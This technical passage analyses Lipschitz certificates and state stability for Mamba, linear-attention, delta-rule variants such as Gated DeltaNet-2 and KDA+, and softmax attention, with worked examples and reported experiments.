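Humphries and Midgley calculated the certificate for two trained models. The data were about 4.55 million rows of order-book records, with 43 input features, from 28 January 2021 for SPY, a fund that follows the S&P 500 index. Each model reads 100 rows and predicts the price change over the next 100. Each has width 64 and two Mamba blocks with 128 channels and 16 state numbers per channel. One model keeps its timescale between 0.001 and 0.1, and the other sets it with softplus. Both use the exact input weight, unlike the released code.

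The models are small, but at least the first one learned to predict returns to some degree. On part of the test data, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.13 with the actual returns (95 per cent interval 0.075 to 0.197).

The table shows each block's certified slope and how much larger the certificate becomes if an additive limit on the timescale replaces the log-scale limit in every cell.

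| Timescale | Block | Certified slope | Additive, 5,000 steps | Additive with floor, any length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.1 | First | 9.34 million | 539 times larger | 23 times larger |
| 0.001 to 0.1 | Second | 6.08 million | 538 times larger | 22 times larger |
| Softplus | First | 18.5 million | 19,500 times larger | $2.1 \times 10^{19}$ times larger |
| Softplus | Second | 14.6 million | 19,700 times larger | $2.8 \times 10^{15}$ times larger |

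The additive certificate is tighter only for about the first eight steps of the model with the limited timescale. With softplus, the certified floors are as low as $1.3 \times 10^{-21}$ and have practically no effect at 5,000 steps.

A slope of 9.34 million holds for every input at every length, but it is too large to be useful in practice. To guarantee that no output moves by more than 0.01, we would need to know the normalised input to within about $10^{-9}$, but 32-bit numbers near 1 are about $10^{-7}$ apart.

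To see how far the outputs can actually move, Humphries and Midgley attacked each block with gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the changed input to increase the change in output. They used four held-out windows at each of four lengths, from 10 to 5,000 steps. With $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the certified slope was between 306,000 and 3.23 million times the largest slope the attacks found. The attacks moved an output by between 2 and 60 times the change in the input. The attack slope grew by a factor of 1.4 to 7.3 from 10 steps to 5,000, partly because a longer sequence has more positions to search for a large change.

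A second calculation shows that most of the gap comes from the certificate, though part of it may come from weak attacks. Humphries and Midgley followed a small change through the block around each known window, instead of taking the worst case over all normalised inputs. They used the values the block computes there, including the actual distance between state and target in place of $2M$. For $\delta$ up to $10^{-4}$, this local bound was at most 12.7 times the attack slope. The choice between a logarithmic and an additive measure of the timescale hardly affected the bound, because for a known input we know the timescale and can convert one limit into the other.

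The local bound holds only for small changes around the windows it was calculated for, so it cannot replace the data-free certificate. It does show that the certificate's looseness comes from the ranges rather than from how the certificate combines the stages.

The loss also builds up unevenly. Humphries and Midgley examined the first block of the model with the limited timescale, comparing the certified limit after each stage with the largest change that random perturbations produced there.

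| Stage | Certified limit divided by largest random change | Factor added by the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Scan input | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| $B$ | 134 | 16 |
| Target | 537 | 4 |
| State | 15,400 | 29 |
| Readout | 324,000 | 21 |
| Output | 46.5 million | 144 |

Random perturbations produce smaller changes than attacks, which is why the last ratio exceeds 3.23 million. In all four blocks, the gate and output projection together contributed the largest factor, 98 to 147. The scan contributed 18 to 39 and the readout 14 to 29.

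Sharpening the cell theorem would recover only a small part of the scan's 18 to 39, because for small changes the theorem is at most about a factor of 2 above the worst case that its assumptions allow. The larger loss comes from assuming that every channel reaches its extreme at the same moment and that all the errors have the same sign. All the channels depend on the same 64 coordinates, which limits how many can be extreme together, but the certificate uses that dependence only in the first linear map.

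### The price at the raw input

The certified slopes refer to changes in the normalised input. Normalisation can enlarge a change in the raw input because it divides by the standard deviation. The effect is mild for typical tokens. In the blocks of the model with the limited timescale, Humphries and Midgley found that normalisation enlarged a small change in the raw token by a factor of at most 3.9 at inputs from the data, where the size of a change is that of its largest coordinate.

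The worst case is a token whose coordinates are all equal. Its standard deviation is zero, so the normalisation divides a small change by $\sqrt\varepsilon$ alone. The factor there was about 653, close to the $2 \times \tfrac{63}{64}/\sqrt{10^{-5}} \approx 623$ that the formula gives for a width of 64, gains of 1 and the common default $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$. Without $\varepsilon$ the factor would have no upper limit near such tokens, though the outputs would stay bounded.

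A token with 64 equal coordinates may never occur in practice, but a certificate for every input has to cover it. By the product rule, the first block's certified slope would then rise from 9.34 million to at least 6 billion with respect to its raw input. Humphries and Midgley do not calculate such a certificate or combine their two blocks into a bound for the whole model, where each block's raw input would matter.

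One could instead assume that every token's standard deviation stays above some limit, and check this while the model runs. This would keep the factor small, but the certificate would hold only for inputs that pass the check.

### Rounding in a trained model

The accumulated rounding errors described in the previous section are large enough to matter in these models. In the model with the limited timescale, they can reach about 1,100 times the error of a single 32-bit step, or $2 \times 10^{-4}M$ in total. For $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the combined rounding errors of two runs exceed the certified change of the state in 49 per cent of the cells in the first block and 61 per cent in the second. A certificate for the 32-bit scan therefore needs an extra term for rounding. This term does not shrink with $\delta$, so it matters most when $\delta$ is small.

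The theorem does not cover transitions that round to exactly 1, and these also occur in this model. The model's slowest decay rate is 0.912, so at a timescale of 0.001 the transition is $e^{-0.000912} \approx 0.9991$. This rounds to 1 in bfloat16, as does any transition above about 0.998.

In 32-bit arithmetic, a transition rounds to 1 when $\lambda\Delta$ is below about $3 \times 10^{-8}$. The softplus model's certified ranges extend far below that. These ranges may include timescales that no real input produces, but the certificate cannot exclude those timescales.

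Humphries and Midgley also did not calculate the certificates fully rigorously. They used ordinary rounding, whereas a strict proof would round every upper bound upward. The resulting relative errors are tiny compared with the certificates' looseness, which is a factor of a million.

### Predictive control with Mamba

*Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control* uses Mamba to forecast a machine's response. The controller plans with these forecasts, carries out only the first step of its best plan, and then plans again from the new state. A stability guarantee for this controller would need a Lipschitz constant of the kind the block certificate provides.

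The experiments went well without one. On a simulated Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system that swings indefinitely if left alone, the controller brought the system to rest from all 100 random starting points, though one run swung more widely before it settled. It then followed a reference signal with an average error of 0.066, compared with 0.072 for an LSTM-based controller. It took 0.018 seconds to make each decision, while the LSTM version took 0.20 seconds, twice the time between control steps. The controller also ran on a physical laboratory device. These results do not rule out instability from untested starting points.

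The paper cites an existing stability theorem for predictive control with learned models. The theorem guarantees that the controlled machine returns to rest exponentially fast if the model and the machine are both Lipschitz continuous and the model's prediction error is proportional to the size of the state and control inputs. The error therefore vanishes at rest.

For the first condition, the paper offers only the sketch mentioned in the previous section. The sketch relies on the product rule, which needs bounded factors, and it assumes the factors are bounded. It gives no numerical constant.

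The network's RMS normalisation can supply that assumption. It comes before the Mamba block and divides each token by the root mean square of its coordinates. With the oscillator's width of 8, each normalised coordinate is at most $\sqrt 8 \approx 2.83$ times its trained gain. Interval arithmetic could carry this limit through the block, as in the order-book models. Because the network uses the simpler input weight of the released code, the certificate would also need an upper limit on the timescale, which the same calculation gives.

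A worst-step bound suits this network especially well because the network's input at each of the ten forecast steps contains the planned control input and a copy of the machine's current state. An error in measuring the state therefore changes every token by the same amount, and a worst-step bound counts that error once.

However, the Lipschitz constant might be far too large to use. If the theorem tolerates less prediction error as the constant grows, as such theorems usually do, a slope in the millions would require a nearly perfect model. A controller visits only a limited range of states and control inputs, so a bound for that range could be much smaller. The factor of 12.7 in the order-book experiment can't serve as that bound, because it applies only to small changes around individual inputs and the bound must hold over the entire range.

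The second condition is also unproven. The network has trained offsets in its first and last layers, and its training doesn't force the prediction error to be zero when the machine is at rest. Even a tight Lipschitz constant would not prove this condition.

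## Linear attention and delta-rule memories

The Mamba certificates depend on transitions that act on each number in the state separately. Linear attention keeps a matrix as its state, and some versions mix the rows of that matrix at every token. Small differences between these update rules determine whether the state stays bounded.

### From attention to a recurrence

Softmax attention weights each past value $v_s$ by the exponential of $q_t \cdot k_s$, divided by a total. Suppose the weight is just the product $q_t \cdot k_s$. The output is then

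$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} (q_t \cdot k_s)\, v_s = S_t^\top q_t, \qquad S_t = \sum_{s \le t} k_s v_s^\top.$$

The query comes out of the sum because each weight is linear in it. The layer no longer needs a cache of past tokens, since it can update one matrix as it goes:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top.$$

The state matrix $S$ has one row per key coordinate and one column per value coordinate, so its size doesn't depend on the length of the text. If the layer stores the value 5 under the key $(1,0)$ and 7 under $(0,1)$, the state is the column $(5,7)$, and the query $(1,0)$ returns 5. Some versions also apply a positive function to keys and queries and divide the output by a running total, but the recurrence for $S$ has the same form.

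Each update below multiplies the old state by a transition $A_t$ and adds a write. When two runs read the same tokens from different starting states, only the transitions affect the gap between them, as in a selective layer. Here the size of a state, $\|S\|$, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The norm of a transition, $\|A\|$, is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, so $\|AS\| \le \|A\|\,\|S\|$.

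### Accumulation and decay

In plain linear attention the transition is the identity, so the difference between two starting states never changes and the layer forgets nothing. If keys have length at most $B_k$ and values at most $B_v$, each write has size at most $B_k B_v$. After $T$ tokens the state can be as large as $T B_k B_v$, and repeating a single token $T$ times can reach this bound.

The state can also grow at a constant rate on random inputs. In *Variational Linear Attention*, Pandey and Singh (2026) measured a state norm of about 1,630 after 1,000 random inputs, an increase of about 1.6 per step. Independent writes of size 1.6 that average to zero would produce a norm of only about 51. But a layer computes the key and the value from the same token, so their product usually has a non-zero average, which accumulates over steps.

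Gated linear attention and Mamba-2, a successor to Mamba, multiply the old state by a factor $\alpha_t$ computed from the token:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top.$$

If $\alpha_t$ never exceeds some $g < 1$, the writes form a geometric series and

$$\|S_t\| \le g^t \|S_0\| + \frac{B_k B_v}{1-g}.$$

With $g = 0.99$ and writes of size at most 1, the bound is 100. It requires a $g$ that holds for every token, which corresponds to the floor on the timescale in Mamba. Mamba's exact update does not need this floor because it scales each write by $1-\alpha_t$. Here each write is added at full size, so the bound grows without limit as $g$ approaches 1.

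The state is much smaller under random inputs. If the writes are independent, average to zero and have size at most 1, the expected squared norm levels off at no more than $1/(1-g^2)$. For $g = 0.99$ that gives a typical norm of about 7.1, against a worst case of 100. This steady-state bound is an average over random sequences, so it is not a certificate for any particular input. For example, a text that repeats one token for a few hundred steps can bring the norm close to 100.

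### The delta rule

Accumulation cannot replace a stored value, since writing a second value under the same key returns the sum of the two. The delta rule first reads the value stored under the key, which is $S_{t-1}^\top k_t$, and then moves it toward the new one:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t\big(v_t - S_{t-1}^\top k_t\big)^\top = (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\, S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top.$$

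With a key of length 1 and $\beta_t = 1$, a query equal to the key afterwards returns exactly $v_t$.

The transition $I - \beta k k^\top$ is symmetric, so its norm is its largest absolute eigenvalue. Its eigenvalue is $1 - \beta|k|^2$ along the key and 1 in every perpendicular direction. If the key has at least two coordinates, the norm is $\max(1, |1-\beta|k|^2|)$, which equals 1 exactly when $0 \le \beta|k|^2 \le 2$. For unit keys, this condition is $0 \le \beta \le 2$. A key of length 2 with $\beta = 1$ would multiply the stored content along that key by $-3$.

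For unit keys, each transition has norm 1, so a product of transitions has norm at most 1 and no order of tokens can enlarge a gap between two starting states. Ordinary squared distance is therefore a common quadratic Lyapunov function. But contraction isn't uniform, because each transition's norm is exactly 1 and content perpendicular to all later keys stays forever. Other content fades when the keys vary, though sometimes slowly. If two keys 10 degrees apart alternate with $\beta = 1$, each step keeps $\cos 10° \approx 0.985$ of a gap in their plane, which halves it about every 45 tokens.

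The erasing step also limits the size of the state. Let $r$ be the value read at the key. For a unit key, the update replaces $r$ by $(1-\beta)r + \beta v$ and leaves everything perpendicular to the key alone. If $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1, this is a weighted average, and the squared length of an average is at most the average of the squared lengths. Hence

$$\|S_t\|^2 \le \|S_{t-1}\|^2 - \beta|r|^2 + \beta|v|^2.$$

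If each value has length at most $V$ and the memory starts at zero, its norm after $T$ tokens is at most $\sqrt{T}\,V$, compared with a bound of $TV$ for plain accumulation.

Some sequences reach this limit. With one value coordinate and two key coordinates, the state is a vector in the plane. If $\beta = 1$ and each new key is perpendicular to the current state, the read is zero, so nothing is erased. The write adds a vector of length $V$ perpendicular to the state, and by Pythagoras the squared norm rises by $V^2$. The state spirals outward and has norm $100V$ after 10,000 tokens. The delta rule alone therefore doesn't give input-to-state stability.

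### Adding decay to the delta rule

Gated DeltaNet multiplies the old state by a scalar $\alpha_t$ before the delta update. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), from the team behind the Kimi language models, gives each key coordinate its own decay:

$$S_t = (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\, D_t\, S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top,$$

where $D_t$ is diagonal with entries between 0 and 1. Both factors of the transition have norm at most 1, so the product does too, even though it is usually not symmetric.

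*Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) also shows that each KDA transition has real eigenvalues strictly between 0 and 1 when its gates are in that range, because a change of coordinates makes the transition symmetric. That change of coordinates depends on $D_t$, which varies from token to token, so the eigenvalues don't control products of transitions, although the norm bound does.

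When every decay factor is at most $g$, the inequality for the delta rule becomes $\|S_t\|^2 \le g^2\|S_{t-1}\|^2 + V^2$. The norm of a state that starts at zero therefore stays below $V/\sqrt{1-g^2}$, which is $7.1V$ for $g = 0.99$. This bound holds for every input to Gated DeltaNet and KDA with $\beta$ at most 1, whereas for a decayed accumulating memory the same value was only the typical norm under random writes.

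### When the erase and write directions differ

All of this requires the update to read and write along the same vector. Some newer layers read along a vector $a$ and write along another, $k$, so the erase part of the transition is $I - ka^\top$. The update then subtracts the value read along $a$ from the state along $k$, where that value need not have been stored.

An extreme case uses the coordinate vectors $e_1$ and $e_2$:

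$$M_1 = I - e_1e_2^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_2 = I - e_2e_1^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$M_1$ subtracts the second row of the state from the first, and $M_2$ subtracts the first from the second. When the rows have opposite signs, each subtraction increases the magnitude of the row it changes. For example, the column $(1,-1)$ becomes $(1,-2)$ under $M_2$ and then $(3,-2)$ under $M_1$.

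Suppose the layer also multiplies the state by 0.9 at each step. Each transition then has spectral radius 0.9, meaning that no eigenvalue exceeds 0.9 in magnitude, and repeating either one makes the state fade. But

$$0.9M_1 \cdot 0.9M_2 = 0.81\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

has the eigenvalue $0.81\,(3+\sqrt5)/2 \approx 2.12$. Alternating the two multiplies the state by about 1,800 in 20 steps without any new write. This is the general problem of switching between stable matrices, produced here by an operation meant to erase.

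A theorem from Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *KDA+*, gives the exact norm of one erase step. Let $k$ have length 1, let $\mu = a \cdot k$, and let $\gamma$ be the length of the part of $a$ perpendicular to $k$. Then, for $\mu$ between 0 and 1,

$$\|I - ka^\top\| = \tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{\mu^2+\gamma^2} + \sqrt{(2-\mu)^2+\gamma^2}\Big).$$

The norm is 1 if $a$ is parallel to $k$ and greater than 1 otherwise. For $M_1$, where $\mu = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$, the norm is $(1+\sqrt5)/2 \approx 1.618$.

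This contradicts a stability result that Pandey and Singh give for their layer, Variational Linear Attention. The layer reads at a unit key $\hat k$ and writes along another unit vector $\hat\alpha$, which it tilts away from directions that earlier tokens have used. Pandey and Singh claim that $I - \hat\alpha\hat k^\top$ has norm exactly 1 for any two unit vectors, but $M_1$ has this form and its norm is 1.618. They show that vectors perpendicular to $\hat k$ keep their length, and then treat 1 as the maximum stretch over all vectors.

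They also report measured norms of 1.000. By the formula above, two unit vectors give a norm that rounds to 1.000 only if they are less than about 2 degrees apart, so the test hardly covered the feature that distinguishes the layer.

In the random-input test, the state norm stayed below 15 for Variational Linear Attention and also stayed bounded for an ordinary delta-rule model. Pandey and Singh attribute the plateau to prediction errors shrinking as the state fits what it has stored. This explanation requires later tokens to agree with earlier ones. In the spiral above, a sequence for the plain delta rule, every prediction error stays at its full size $V$.

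### An exact test for a single step

Decay can compensate for a mismatch between the two directions, and a short calculation tells how much it takes. Wang (2026), in *Recurrent Amplification and Exact Nonexpansiveness Criteria for Query-Driven Erasure*, considers transitions $A = (I - ka^\top)D$ with a unit key and a diagonal decay matrix $D$ whose entries are $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_d$. Choose a threshold $\eta$ larger than every $\delta_j$. Then $\|A\| \le \eta$ if and only if

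$$z^\top H^{-1} z \le 1, \qquad z = D(a-k), \qquad H = \mathrm{diag}(\eta^2 - \delta_j^2) + (Dk)(Dk)^\top.$$

The proof splits $I - ka^\top$ into $(I - kk^\top) - k(a-k)^\top$. The first part produces vectors perpendicular to $k$ and the second produces vectors along $k$, so their squared lengths add. This gives $\eta^2 I - A^\top A = H - zz^\top$. Subtracting $zz^\top$ from a positive definite $H$ leaves no negative eigenvalue exactly when $z^\top H^{-1}z \le 1$. Since $H$ is a diagonal matrix plus one outer product, the test needs only a few sums over the $d$ coordinates. The test agreed with a full singular value decomposition on all 1,800 random transitions tried.

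If every token passes the test with $\eta = 1$, the gap between states that evolve from two different starting points never grows. If every token passes with a fixed $\eta < 1$, the update contracts uniformly, so the state stays bounded when the writes are bounded.

Wang applies the test to QED, a proposed layer that adds to the erase vector a multiple $\lambda$ of the part of the query perpendicular to the key. If $\alpha$ is a scalar decay, $\beta$ a scalar gate and $q^\perp$ this part of the query, the condition for norm at most 1 is

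$$\alpha^2(1-\beta)^2 + \frac{\alpha^2\beta^2\lambda^2|q^\perp|^2}{1-\alpha^2} \le 1.$$

A data-free certificate must hold for the worst admissible token. The left side of the condition is largest when $\beta$ is near 1 and the query is perpendicular to the key, and the condition then becomes $\alpha^2(1+\lambda^2) \le 1$. QED limits $\lambda$ to 0.25, so a decay of at most 0.970 at every token is enough. But a memory with a decay of 0.970 loses half its content in 23 tokens. At $\lambda = 0.03$, near QED's initial value, the allowed decay is 0.99955 and the half-life is about 1,500 tokens.

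The query term doesn't change the eigenvalues of a transition with scalar gates, which are $\alpha(1-\beta)$ and $\alpha$. Wang constructs a sequence in which the state grows anyway. There are $d$ tokens, and token $i$ has the key $e_i$ and a query that points mostly toward minus the sum of the other coordinate vectors. At token $i$ the transition leaves the other coordinates alone, apart from the decay, and replaces coordinate $s_i$ by

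$$\alpha\Big[(1-\beta)s_i + c\sum_{j \ne i}s_j\Big],$$

with a small positive $c$ proportional to $\beta\lambda$. In Wang's example, with $d = 32$, $\alpha = 0.995$, $\beta = 0.8$ and $\lambda = 0.24$, the constant $c$ is about 0.034. If all coordinates equal 1, the 31 others contribute 1.05 and the old value 0.2, so the coordinate rises to about 1.25 before decay. After all 32 tokens, decay has removed only 15 per cent. The transition for a full period has spectral radius 1.264, so repeating the tokens in order enlarges the state tenfold about every 320 tokens.

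Reversing the sign of each query's perpendicular part doesn't change the eigenvalues or norm of any transition, so each still has a spectral radius of 0.995 and a norm of 1.013. But the spectral radius of the product of transitions over one period falls to 0.223, and the state shrinks. The two sequences therefore can't be distinguished by the eigenvalues and norms of their individual transitions.

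Wang also tested features from a trained model, Qwen3.5-0.8B-Base, whose linear-attention layers are of the Gated DeltaNet type. Wang held the model's keys, queries and gates fixed and added the query term with $\lambda = 0.24$. Gaps still shrank in 11 of the 12 sampled attention heads. In the remaining head, the largest possible gain over 4,096 tokens of repeated text rose from 0.9994 to 1.398. That head's memory decays very slowly, typically by about $8 \times 10^{-9}$ per token.

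Random testing would have missed this growth. None of 100,000 random starting gaps grew, and the largest gain was 0.795. The term was added to a model trained without it, so the result doesn't show how a model trained with QED would behave.

The test can also be too strict. With $\alpha = 0.995$ and $\beta = 0.8$ imposed on the same features, every step in all 36 sequences failed the test, yet every prefix that Wang checked shrank all gaps. Successive steps seldom stretched the same directions.

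The correction in *Q-Delta* also combines what the state returns for the key with what it returns for the query. The paper claims that errors contract geometrically under conditions it describes as mild and empirical. Those conditions depend on the data, so the result is not a data-free certificate.

### Gated DeltaNet-2 and its training failures

KDA uses one number, $\beta_t$, to control both how much it erases and how much it writes. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, replace it with two vectors of gates, an erase gate $b_t$ over the key coordinates and a write gate $w_t$ over the value coordinates:

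$$S_t = \big(I - k_t(b_t \odot k_t)^\top\big)D_t\,S_{t-1} + k_t(w_t \odot v_t)^\top.$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry. If all entries of $b_t$ are equal, the erase vector $b_t \odot k_t$ is parallel to the key, and the transition can't enlarge any vector. If they differ, the erase vector and the key point in different directions.

The separate erase gates improve retrieval. Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on sequences of about 4,000 tokens. When they replaced the entries of $b_t$ with their average, which makes the erase step non-expansive, accuracy on one 4,000-token test of finding a stored item among several fell from 37.8 to 30.6 per cent.

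The norm formula also gives the worst case over all gates. For a given $\mu$, $\gamma^2$ is at most $\mu - \mu^2$ when the gates lie between 0 and 1, and the norm is largest at $\mu = 1/3$, where it approaches $2/\sqrt3 \approx 1.155$. A decay of at most 0.866 on every coordinate would therefore certify the layer for all inputs, but its memory would halve within five tokens.

Zhang and colleagues found that these expanding steps cause failures in training on long sequences. They trained Gated DeltaNet-2 models of about 1.6 billion parameters on sequences of 65,536 tokens. Half the models used only linear-attention layers, and half used one full-attention layer after every three linear ones. With four seed settings for each design, the loss became undefined in 3 of 8 pretraining runs and in 4 of 8 runs that trained on question answering from random weights. The four failures in the second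 group include a run that finished normally the first time but failed when repeated. None of the five runs that continued from completed pretraining failed.

One run finished pretraining even though an entry of its state had reached $3.2 \times 10^{36}$, about 1% of the largest 32-bit floating-point number (about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$). Finishing a run therefore does not show that its state was under control. The layer normalises what it reads from the state before passing it on, which may be why such values can go unnoticed until they overflow.

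To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues reloaded the last checkpoint before one pretraining failure and replayed the sequence that triggered it. In the attention head they examined, the state was no longer finite at token 52,736. About 90 per cent of the transitions had a norm above 1, and the largest was 1.135. The state still grew when they removed all writes after the first 64 tokens and kept the same transitions, so the transitions alone could cause the growth. KDA and the original Gated DeltaNet remained stable on the same sequence with their own weights.

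The growth can be slow. A state that starts near 1 and overflows after 52,736 tokens has grown by only 0.17 per cent per token on average. At that rate, it would grow less than a thousandfold over 4,000 tokens, so training on shorter sequences might never reveal the problem.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that the state can grow without bound even when the gates are admissible. In their example, two tokens alternate. One has the key $(2,1)/\sqrt5$ and erase gates $(0.2, 0.8)$, and the other has the key $(1,2)/\sqrt5$ and erase gates $(0.8, 0.2)$. Even with a decay of 0.99 at every step and no new writes, each pair of tokens multiplies the state by about 1.078. A state of size 1 would exceed the 32-bit floating-point range after about 2,400 tokens.

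### The remedy in KDA+

KDA+ keeps the gates separate but makes the erase step symmetric. It applies the square root of the erase gate to each side by defining $u_t = \sqrt{b_t} \odot k_t$ and using the transition $(I - u_tu_t^\top)D_t$. Since $\|u_t\| \le 1$, this is a delta-rule transition with norm at most 1.

Using $u_t$ for writing as well would cause a new problem. When an erase gate is near 0, the layer could no longer write to that coordinate. KDA+ therefore adds part of the missing write back:

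$$S_t = (I - u_tu_t^\top)D_t\,S_{t-1} + (u_t+r_t)(w_t \odot v_t)^\top, \qquad r_t = \sqrt{1-d_t^2} \odot (k_t - u_t),$$

where $d_t$ contains the decay factors. A coordinate that decays strongly gets a large extra write, and one that hardly decays gets almost none.

This balance limits how fast the state can grow. Zhang and colleagues prove that $\|S_t\|^2$ exceeds $\|S_{t-1}\|^2$ by at most $\tfrac32 V^2$ at each token, so from a zero start

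$$\|S_T\| \le \sqrt{3T/2}\;V.$$

The bound holds even if the decay factors have no upper limit below 1. If the layer added the whole missing write regardless of decay, the transitions would still be non-expansive, but the state could grow in proportion to $T$. When every decay factor is at most $\rho < 1$, the state also stays within $V/(1-\rho)$ at every length.

The table compares the bounds for unit keys, values of length at most 1 and a zero initial state. The delta-rule rows assume gates between 0 and 1.

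| Update | Largest norm of one transition | State after 65,536 tokens, decay up to 1 | State at any length, decay up to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation with decay | 1 | 65,536 | 100 |
| Gated DeltaNet and KDA | 1 | 256 | 7.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 1.155 | can overflow | can overflow |
| KDA+ | 1 | 314 | 100 |

In the recurrent-only design, KDA+ scored 11.6 at 128,000 tokens on RULER, a benchmark of long-context retrieval, while KDA scored 10.0 and Gated DeltaNet-2 scored 4.8. All of these scores are low, and KDA predicted ordinary text slightly better. With some full-attention layers, KDA+ scored 8.8 and Gated DeltaNet-2 scored 8.6, while β-Guard, a competing fix that limits how much the erase gates differ, scored 10.5. The main comparison used a single seed setting, in which Gated DeltaNet-2 also finished training. It therefore measures quality, and the claim of stability depends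 on the theorem.

### Changing the input

These results either compare runs on the same tokens or bound the state of one run. When two runs have different tokens, their keys and gates also differ, and so do their transitions. Each step then adds the difference in transitions, multiplied by the whole state, to the gap between the runs' states, as in a selective scan.

Even a state that never grows can be extremely sensitive. An example is two runs of the plain delta rule with $\beta = 1$, two key coordinates and one value coordinate. In both runs, the first token writes the value $V$ under the key $e_2$. In the first run, all later tokens have the key $e_1$ and the value 0. They read 0 and erase nothing, so the state stays at $(0,V)$.

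In the second run, the later keys are $e_1$ tilted by 0.01 radians, alternately to one side and the other. Each of these keys after the first erases the part of the state along it and keeps a fraction $\cos 0.02 \approx 0.9998$ of the state. After 10,000 tokens, only about 13.5 per cent remains. The final states of the two runs therefore differ by about $0.86V$, although no key differs by more than 0.01 between the runs and neither state is ever larger than $V$.

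A tilt of 0.001 has the same effect after a million tokens. The ratio of output change to input change therefore has no upper limit as the tilt shrinks and the sequence grows, so no finite bound on the worst-step incremental gain holds at every length.

The log-scale argument for Mamba doesn't rule this out. It relies on the fact that a Mamba step that forgets little also disturbs the state little. Here, changing a key's direction disturbs the state in proportion to everything stored in it, even when the transition barely shrinks the existing gap.

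Capping the decay factors below 1 restores a bound on the gap between two runs. Suppose every decay factor is at most 0.99 and both runs have the same decay factors, gates $\beta \le 1$ and values, but each unit key turns by at most 0.01 radians between runs. By the bound for Gated DeltaNet and KDA, the state's norm is at most $7.1V$. At each token, the change in the key then adds at most about $0.07V$ to the gap through the erase step and at most $0.01V$ through the write. Since decay shrinks the existing gap at every token, the total is at most about $8V$ at any length.

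The certified slope for this one layer is about $800V$, before counting changes in the gates, so a key change of 0.01 gives a bound of about $8V$ on the change in state. That is more than half of $14.2V$, the largest possible distance between two states of size at most $7.1V$. At a decay of 0.999, the certified slope is about $23{,}000V$.

The layer's output $S_t^\top q_t$ adds a further term, because the state also multiplies the change in the query. Normalising the keys to unit length can also turn a small change in a very short key into a large change of direction, just as layer normalisation enlarges changes to tokens whose coordinates are nearly equal. A bound with respect to the raw tokens therefore also needs a lower limit on the length of the keys before normalisation, or a small constant in the denominator to prevent division by nearly zero.

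## Why softmax attention has no global Lipschitz constant, and what holds on bounded inputs

Capping the decay factors below 1 bounded the sensitivity of the delta-rule memory. Softmax attention has no such factor. Its output is a weighted average of past values, so it can never be larger than the largest of them, but an arbitrarily small change in the input can shift the weight from one value to another.

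### The softmax and the layer around it

Luo and colleagues prove that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2 in Euclidean distance. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves a version that suits attention better. For any number of keys, the absolute changes in the weights add up to at most half the difference between the largest and smallest score changes. For example, if ten thousand scores each move by at most 0.1, the absolute changes in the weights add up to at most 0.1.

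Softmax attention has no global Lipschitz constant because it multiplies queries by keys and weights by values. A small shift in the weights can change the output a lot if the values are far apart. For example, moving 0.05 of the weight from a value of $-100$ to a value of 100 changes the output by 10. A change in a query or a key also has a larger effect on their product when the other is large, so limiting the values alone doesn't give a global Lipschitz constant. With two keys, values 0 and 1, and a query of 100, the output can change 25 times as fast as a key.

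To see how the two multiplications combine, write the tokens as $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and let $W = W_Q^\top W_K/\sqrt d$, so that token $i$ gives token $j$ the score $x_i^\top W x_j$. With $w_{ij}$ for the resulting weights, the output is

$$y_i = W_V m_i, \qquad m_i = \sum_j w_{ij}x_j.$$

Now change every token $x_j$ by a small $\epsilon_j$. The scores change by

$$ds_{ij} = \epsilon_i^\top W x_j + x_i^\top W\epsilon_j.$$

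A weight grows only if its score rises by more than the weighted average of the score changes:

$$dw_{ij} = w_{ij}\Big(ds_{ij} - \sum_k w_{ik}\,ds_{ik}\Big).$$

Substituting both into the change of $m_i$ and collecting terms gives

$$dm_i = \underbrace{\sum_j w_{ij}\epsilon_j}_{\text{content}} + \underbrace{\sum_j w_{ij}(x_j-m_i)\,x_i^\top W\epsilon_j}_{\text{keys}} + \underbrace{\Sigma_i W^\top\epsilon_i}_{\text{query}},$$

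where

$$\Sigma_i = \sum_j w_{ij}(x_j-m_i)(x_j-m_i)^\top.$$

The content term is the average of the changes, so it never exceeds the largest of them. The key term comes from tokens that become easier or harder to attend to. In the query term, $\Sigma_i$ is the covariance of the tokens under the attention weights of token $i$. It measures how spread out the attended tokens are and grows with the square of their size.

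### Three tokens and a slope of 6,667

Take three tokens with one coordinate each, $0$, $s$ and $-s$, and set all projections to 1. The first token gives every token the score 0, so its weights are all $1/3$ and its output is 0. The variance of the tokens under these weights is $2s^2/3$. The key term vanishes because the first token is zero, and the content term adds $1/3$. The derivative of the first output with respect to the first token is therefore

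$$\frac{2s^2}{3}+\frac13,$$

which is about 67 for $s = 10$ and about 6,667 for $s = 100$. In a causal layer, where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, the same thing happens if the zero token comes last.

The steep part is very narrow. For $s = 100$, moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 moves its output from 0 to 57.5. At 0.05 the output is 99.3, close to its limit of 100, and at 0.1 the slope has fallen to 0.46. The output moves by about $s$ while the token moves by about $1/s$, so the slope grows like $s^2$. Random tests would rarely sample this region, but a certificate for all inputs has to cover it.

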